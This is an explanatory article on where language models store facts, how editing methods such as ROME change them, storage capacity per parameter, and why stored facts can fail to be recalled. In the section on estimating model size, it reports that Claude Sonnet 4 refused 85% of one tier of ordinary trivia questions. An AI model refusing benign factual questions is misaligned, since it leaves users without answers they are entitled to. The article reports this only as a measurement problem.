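Suppose a language model wrongly gives Dante's birthplace as Ravenna. If the model worked like a database, a developer could find the parameters behind that answer and change them once. The model would then answer Florence to every later question about his birthplace, and its unrelated answers would stay the same. Researchers have been trying to make such edits since about 2020, and their results test the database comparison more directly than probes do.

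### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched for facts in individual neurons. BERT-base has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each, about 37,000 in total. For each fact, they looked for the neurons that raise the probability of the right answer in a blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation (its memory coefficient) for this prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the researchers fix the activation at w. The score is

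Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. An ordinary gradient measures this rate only at the neuron's normal activation, and it can be close to zero even for an important neuron if the probability has levelled off there. Integrated gradients adds up the rate along the whole path from zero to the normal activation, which Dai and colleagues approximated in 20 steps. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the answer would lose if the neuron were silent.

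Some high-scoring neurons might help with grammar or common phrases rather than the fact. To remove them, the team scored neurons on several paraphrases of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The number is small because the team adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons" on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

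Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2%. These are relative changes, so a 29% drop would take an answer from a probability of 60% to about 43%, and it could still rank first. The drop is also partly a result of how the neurons were selected, since the selection score measures how much the answer depends on each neuron.

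Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer from each knowledge neuron's value vector and added eight times the word vector of the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never made the new answer the top prediction.

A method that edits facts successfully one time in three is of little use. Niu and colleagues cite a later evaluation on other models in which the method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. In their own tests on grammar, suppressing the neurons they found reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. Suppressing the neuron for "these" and "those" also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can go with a singular noun,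 as in "scattered rioting". They took this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second weight matrix of one middle feed-forward layer instead of single neurons. They chose the layer with causal tracing.

In ROME, "key" and "value" have slightly different meanings from those in Geva's account. The key k is the full list of memory coefficients at one position, and the value v is the layer's full output there. The matrix W turns one into the other, so v = Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

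1. Choose a key for the subject. The researchers put about 50 short random texts in front of "The Space Needle", record the coefficients at its last token each time, and average them to get k*.
2. Solve for a value that yields the new object. An optimisation procedure searches for an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. No parameters change in this step.
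3. Change the matrix so that it turns k* into v*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records how strongly the coefficients occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ is the desired output minus the current output, divided by a number that makes Ŵk* equal v*. The method is called "rank-one" because every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector.

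A layer with two coefficients and two outputs shows how this works. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and leave out C. If k* = (2, 1), the current output is (2, 1). Suppose the new fact needs v* = (2, 6). Then Λ = (0, 5)/5 = (0, 1), and the new matrix is

Ŵ = [1 0; 2 2]

which gives Ŵk* = (2, 6) as required. The edit has no effect on a subject with the key (1, −2), because its dot product with k* is zero. But for a subject with the key (1, 1), the output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 4). An edit can therefore spill over to subjects with similar keys. C⁻¹ reduces the risk by giving less weight to patterns that many texts share.

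In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to store the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model described him as working with a fellow physician and as the inventor of the first vaccine, although the edit had mentioned neither. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit. Several other editing methods changed Millikan's field too, to medicine or biology.

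"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts written for this purpose. The table shows results, in percent, for 7,500 of these facts in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
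| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

In the first two columns, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. In the last column, it succeeds if the original object stays more probable for similar subjects. ROME did well on all three measures, while ordinary training also changed most of the neighbouring facts. But the scores compare only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would write something else.

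ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads changes over several layers and can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. AlphaEdit, a later method described in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), limits changes to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) still starts from Wk = v and looks for a change to W that gives the new value while preserving a sample of old ones.

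### Editing where tracing does not point

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as evidence for where the model stores facts. Their edits carried over best to paraphrases when made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects on average.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If the success of an edit depends on changing the layers that store the fact, ROME should work better in the layers that tracing picks out.

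The size of the tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation in scores for tracing to explain. They partly addressed this by trying other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the main comparison with paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

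Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the same place as in GPT-type models, but editing there did not give the same results.

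### What an edit misses

*ALOE* (2026) divides editing a fact in a language model into a "write" problem, what to add for the new fact, and an "address" problem, when to add it. If the address is too narrow, the edit misses rewordings of the question, whereas a correction to a database doesn't have to be repeated for each wording of a query. If the address is too broad, the edit changes answers to other questions.

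Niu and colleagues found that ROME edits did not reliably carry over to synonyms or reversed statements. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit, the model named Rome as the capital of Canada, but it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with a phrase about Canada's system of government. It also still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy, though this is weak evidence because Rome really is Italy's capital. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

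Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits and test questions built from Wikidata. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts needed for the answer. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows some of the tests, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL.

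| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

The last row measures damage, because adding a sibling should not change Prince's mother. Edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Across the editing methods and models that Cohen and colleagues tested, average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. They got better results with a much simpler method, which leaves the parameters alone and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With this method, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 29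 points higher than it did with ROME.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models tend to give the new answer even when the question is the opposite of the one in the edit. The edit seems to have linked the subject to the new answer regardless of what the question means.

Part of the early success of model editing came from lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used editing to try to correct models' wrong answers to questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). Earlier evaluations had given the model the correct first part of an answer before checking the next part, and had cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. A model could therefore score well even if, without this help, it would have started with the wrong name or gone on to contradict itself.

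When Yang and colleagues let the model write its own answer and had another model judge it, average success across six editing methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. ROME did better than most, with 58.5% success on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but this fell to 41.1% when the question was paraphrased. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success across the methods was about 10%.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that later edits erase earlier ones, and that ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. Repeated edits with either method also changed more and more neighbouring facts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also notes that edited facts are less stable than facts from the original training, and that models can return to their old answers.

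Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the wider damage. A layer's output varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If σ is a direction's singular value, a measure of the total variation in that direction over n inputs, the typical size of the output there is σ/√n. An edit that moves the output by c in that direction causes a relative change of

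R = √n·|c| / σ

so even a tiny edit can be large compared with the usual signal if σ is small. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the largest σ was more than 100 million times the smallest. A single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions. This doesn't prove that the weak directions matter, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that they carry meaning. But in their experiments, editing parameters consistently damaged the models' general abilities, and a simple system that looked up the new facts in an external store did better in every condition.

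### Separate parameters for separate question formats

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a model has a single entry for each fact. They used five relations, such as countries and their capitals, and asked about each fact in several formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

Their first experiment followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through 105 saved stages of its training. Let E(f, t) be the stage at which the model can reliably produce fact f in format t. Let E(f, other) be the earliest stage at which it can produce f in any other format, and E(t) the stage at which it has learned to handle format t in general. If all formats draw on a single store, then

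E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

The model could complete sentences from about training step 70,000 and answer open questions from about step 85,000. If it could already complete "The capital of France is", it should also have been able to answer "What is the capital of France?" by step 85,000.

Of 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 could be used to test this prediction, and the fact did not emerge in time in 47.9% of those 1,031. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figure was 50.3%. Results also varied by format, with facts emerging in time in 72.3% of the multiple-choice cases but only 31.9% of the completion cases.

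A simpler explanation for some of these failures may be that recognising the right answer in a list takes less knowledge than producing it. A model with one weak entry for a fact might therefore pass a multiple-choice question long before an open one. The results partly fit this. When the smaller model could already complete a fact as a sentence, the fact appeared on time in another format in 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the format. In the remaining cases, the model failed to answer in the other format even though it had learned that format.

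The second experiment looked for the parameters themselves, in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and format, a search procedure selected a small set of feed-forward neurons and attention heads that had to meet three conditions:

- Necessity: switching the set off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Sufficiency: the set carries enough information to bring the answer back. To test this, the researchers replaced the subject, such as "France", with meaningless characters. They then copied in the selected components' activations from the original question.
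- Specificity: changing the set has little effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

They tested the selected sets on wordings the search had not used. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% on its target and changed it by at most 8% elsewhere. For the same facts, copying in the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy the model had lost when the subject was hidden. In the largest model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, switching off a set cut accuracy by 10% to 93% on its target and changed it by at most 2% elsewhere.

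The search never used the same component twice for one fact, so the sets could not overlap. When Elhelo and colleagues removed this rule, two formats for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons. Random choice from the same layers would give about 0.4%, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

Elhelo and colleagues respond to the objection that the model has a single store for each fact and a separate mechanism for reading it in each format. If so, switching off a reading mechanism should damage every fact in that format, and switching off a fact's store should damage that fact in every format, but neither happened. A mechanism that reads only one fact in only one format must already contain information about that fact, so it's hard to separate from storage.

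Their reply is limited because the search penalised any set that affected other facts or formats, so it would tend to miss any parameters that several formats share. The experiment shows that format-specific parameters exist and matter a great deal for some answers, but not that they hold everything the model knows about a fact. Elhelo and colleagues say that other parameters may contribute. They also tested only well-known facts that the models could give in every format.

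Even with this limit, the result undermines the comparison with a database, where an editor can correct a record without knowing how anyone will query it. In these models, the parameters that matter for a fact depend partly on the form of the question.

This makes facts hard to delete. Elhelo and colleagues switched off the set of parameters for a fact in one format, then tested the model with and without thinking, which means generating text before answering. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, switching off a set cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it could think first. Switching off the set for whichever other format did the most harm cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with thinking. A model that thinks seems to draw on the parameters for several formats, so it can often recover a fact that an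 editor has removed from only one of them.

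## How many facts the parameters can hold

A model can hold only a limited amount of factual information, however it spreads each fact across its parameters. Researchers express this limit in bits per parameter. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a fact with V equally likely answers takes log₂ V bits. If Dante were equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities, his birthplace would take log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

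*MLPs are Hebbians* includes a short counting argument for the limit. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. K independent facts with V possible answers each can combine in V^K ways, and the model needs a different setting for each combination. Therefore

bW ≥ K log₂ V

Storing the birth cities of a million people takes at least 7.6 million bits, so a model with 8-bit parameters needs at least 956,000 parameters to hold them. Training does not find the most compact setting of the parameters, so only experiments can show how close real models come to this minimum.

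### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's attributes at random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
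| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | set by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

If the data covers 10 million people, with 160 million possible names, learning which names occur also adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits per person. This brings the whole collection to about 516 million bits.

Most models learn some facts only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtract what is still missing:

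bits per parameter = N × (log₂ N₀ − p₁ + log₂ S₀ − p₂) / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the number of parameters. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's average training penalties on the names and attributes, in bits. Partial knowledge therefore counts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that recalls only the year of a birth date still earns 7.6 of the 16 bits.

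The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and were trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording. At every size, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Most of this knowledge was usable. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models at the limit of their capacity.

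Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, so the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, or about a quarter of the theoretical limit for 8-bit parameters. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models with no feed-forward layers also stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts on their own. When training repeated each fact only 100 times, though, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

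Repetition mattered a great deal, and so did the rest of the training text. In some runs, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the text from biographies of 100 million other people, a pool so large that most of them appeared no more than once. This imitates the many one-off details on the web, such as serial numbers. The capacities below are approximate and count only the useful facts.

| Rest of the training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Bits per parameter |
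|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 0.3 |
| 100 million other people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
| The same 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | 1 |

The one-off biographies cut capacity by a factor of 20 when each useful biography was repeated 100 times, while heavy repetition of a few facts did not reduce it. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography restored much of the lost capacity, although the models were never trained on what the token meant. A web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a document might have the same effect in real training data.

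### Memorising random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They wanted to separate memorising from generalising, since a model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have either memorised or calculated it.

In their first experiment, there was nothing to generalise. They trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. A model that gives a string the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount it has memorised:

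memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p)

If a model can encode a 704-bit string in 100 bits, it has memorised 604 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at roughly the same number of bits per parameter in models of different sizes. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

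The two estimates measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the bits in the facts, although their models also use parameters on the English sentences around them, and the models have to find each fact from a person's name. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their models only have to continue a string from its beginning. Their figure is therefore closer to raw storage capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter is the better guide to how many facts a model can hold in a usable form.

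Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text. To remove generalisation, they counted only the bits that a model saved beyond what a reference model trained on more data saved. By this definition, Dante's birthplace would count mostly as generalisation, because the reference model would have learned it too. The method is good at detecting memorised passages but does not count facts.

Both studies found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) argue that this underestimates how much transformers can store, because earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise sets of 45 to 49,920 random triples. The vector length needed grew only with the logarithm of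 the number of triples.

This does not break the counting limit, because each entity in their experiment has its own token and learned vector, and the table of these vectors grows with the data. Basareh and colleagues report the table separately from the other parameters. A commercial model has no separate vector for every person and town, since it builds most names from a fixed set of word pieces. The result from Basareh and colleagues may be better evidence of how compactly a transformer can connect entities it already has vectors for than of how many obscure people it can learn.

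### How much of Wikipedia would fit

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold

7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits = 1.75 gigabytes

Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in 2024, and they put the textbooks at under 16 billion words.

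They did not measure the knowledge in these texts. Their estimate is right only if the texts average less than 0.7 bits per word, but the sample biography in their paper has 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 per word. At that density, Wikipedia alone would contain 4 billion bits and fit easily, but Wikipedia and the textbooks together would contain 18 billion and would not fit. Ordinary prose probably contains fewer new facts per word than a list of biographical details, so the estimate could still be right.

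Wikidata is harder to fit. Choosing one of its 123 million entries takes about 27 bits. If each of its 1.62 billion statements took that much, the total would be 44 billion bits, enough to fill 22 billion parameters at 2 bits each. This is rough because many statements have only a few plausible answers and others contain long strings. Basareh and colleagues cite a far higher 2024 estimate by Lu and other researchers, who trained models on triples and concluded that memorising Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The models behind that estimate saw each fact only 50 to 200 times, although recall was still improving at 1,000 exposures.

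These comparisons assume that a developer repeats every fact about 1,000 times and uses all the parameters for facts. A real model also needs parameters for grammar, other languages, programming and reasoning, and most of its training text comes from other sources. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of its training text.

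### Why common facts get the space

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how the number of times a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model learns it. They used software to find names in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. About 60% of the documents counted this way contained at least some relevant information, based on a sample they checked by hand.

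BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the training text contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests these questions are not harder in themselves.

To test whether having more relevant documents causes a model to answer better, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the data. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had only a few to begin with, both models did about equally badly.

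More text of the same kind would not have helped much, because the data sets they compared covered the same facts in similar proportions. Accuracy on questions about rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, a demanding target because those people could read the source text.

Newer evidence supports the effect of frequency but not the pessimism about model size. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied small models whose training text is entirely public. A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of search questions whose answers were in its training text, and 0.8% of those whose answers the researchers could not find there. In the larger models they tested, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers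 found in 1 to 5.

Models with 561 million parameters showed no such increase, and Gu and colleagues suggest that these models were too small to memorise the answers. But the models scored below 10% even when given a passage containing the answer, so they may have been unable to do the task at all.

Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested. The largest open models have about 1.6 trillion parameters. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters can hold 250 gigabytes, probably hundreds of times the content of Wikipedia. Lack of space is therefore no longer the main obstacle for facts of this kind.

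### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many parameters their models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the numbers from the obscure facts the models know. A person can deduce the answer to a mathematics problem but not the founding year of a minor museum, so a model that knows many facts like the museum's founding year must have enough parameters to store them.

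Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, sorted by which of six models of increasing size could answer them. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer. Many of the harder questions ask for the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

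A model's score A is its average accuracy over the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N in billions of parameters, his published estimates imply roughly

A = 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Even if a model ten times larger holds ten times as many facts, its score rises much more slowly because the extra facts are rarer. The linear relationship between score and the logarithm of size is also partly a result of the design, because the tiers were defined using models of increasing size.

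Li estimates the size of a closed model from its score, using the line fitted to open models. An 8-point error in the score changes the size estimate about threefold. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of 3. Some were much worse, such as an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.

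The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers but, contrary to the paper's description, did not let any tier's score fall below zero. This raised the scores of small models, which flattened the line and inflated the estimates for large ones. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC take this as a sign that the method is unreliable and do not treat 1.5 trillion as the true size.

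Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days, and that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. His revised version drops the deductions, removes 89 questions and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Above a trillion parameters, the line is fitted to open models of only two sizes.

Refusals add to the uncertainty, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that lacks the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older model refused 15%.

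The results for open models are more dependable because their sizes are known. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that scores rise with the logarithm of size. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Sturb and LawrenceC also confirmed that the total number of parameters predicts these models' scores better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their synthetic biographies, where a model that used 8.8% of its parameters per token lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

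Li's questions also show that a model can know a frequently mentioned subject well and still lack a particular fact about it. For institutions and places with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. For those with articles in five or fewer editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Even a famous bridge that appears in thousands of documents may have its opening year mentioned in only a few of them.

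Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models do much better on many reasoning tests, and a proposed "Densing Law" holds that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. That would raise scores on Li's questions by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he found that scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The result held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran on the first version.

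The data rule out the fast improvement but not a slow one. At the top of the interval, scores would rise by 4 points a year, about as much as from making a model 1.8 times larger. If newer models refuse more often, their scores could understate the improvement. So far, though, developers have had much more success in making a model of a given size reason better than in increasing the number of obscure facts it holds.

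## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked. In this section, a fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original context, and recalled if the model also answers questions about it. The difference matters to developers who want a model to answer without documents, because a larger model or more training text can supply a missing fact but may do little to help the model recall one it already encodes.

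### Memorised biographies

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store many facts during training that it cannot use. This is hard to test with web text, because a model that answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" may have seen that exact question. They therefore used invented people, as in their later work on capacity. Each of the 100,000 people had a six-sentence biography, with one attribute per sentence.

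They trained a small GPT-2-style model on the biographies alone, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, so it had to answer from what it had learned from the biographies.

Each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. When continuing a biography, the model got the first token of an attribute right more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed on the questions.

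Accuracy on the same test rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different phrasing and sentence order. Accuracy was 41% with five phrasings in a fixed order, and 70% with the same six sentences in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's final-layer vectors at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that came earlier, roughly "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about the birth date, which always came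 directly after the name.

In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every attribute as soon as the name was complete. This fits the account of recall in GPT-type models, in which later layers extract the answer from the vector at the end of the subject's name. If training has not tied the employer to the name, later layers cannot extract it from that vector.

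The near-zero result comes from an extreme case. Accuracy also rose for people with a single biography when other people in the training text had several. When training included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with single biographies. Real training text contains varied accounts of famous people and many questions with answers, so a fact that appears there in only one wording is probably easier to recall than it was in the strictest version of the experiment.

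### Study material that the model writes

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, used varied training text to teach a model the contents of real documents. The model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, putting its events on a timeline or writing quiz questions. It then applies each proposal separately, and the resulting text becomes training data.

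The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of questions. The first contains 3,449 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, taken from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The second, FinanceBench, asks about companies' financial filings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and for FinanceBench it counts only the fact-finding questions.

| Training or help | Wikipedia questions | Financial filings |
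|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, with a description of the test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No training, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the right document in the prompt | 90.6 | 92.5 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well without documents as the untrained 8B model did with the right document. That baseline is low, however, because the untrained model is poor at answering questions from a document. The larger model answered about nine in ten questions from the same documents.

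Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words of Active Reading study material for documents that make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. That is almost as many words as in all of English Wikipedia. When they added study material for 16 times as many documents, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and mixing in much more ordinary web text.

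They then generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 167,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%, compared with 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On TriviaQA, a set of more ordinary trivia questions, it scored 68.5%, compared with 82.7% for the larger model.

### The reversal curse

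Paraphrases help less if they all mention the subject and object in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order, and asked questions in both directions.

When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description. When the name came first, it correctly described the person 50.0% of the time but never gave the right name in reply to the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The failure persisted in models of different sizes and when the training data included other facts stated in both orders.

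Next-token training may explain why a model that has learned "A is B" can fail to recall A when asked about B. Training on that sentence makes B more likely after A, but it never requires the model to produce A from B, so it doesn't strengthen that connection. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for models trained to fill in hidden words. These models answered reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the first entity.

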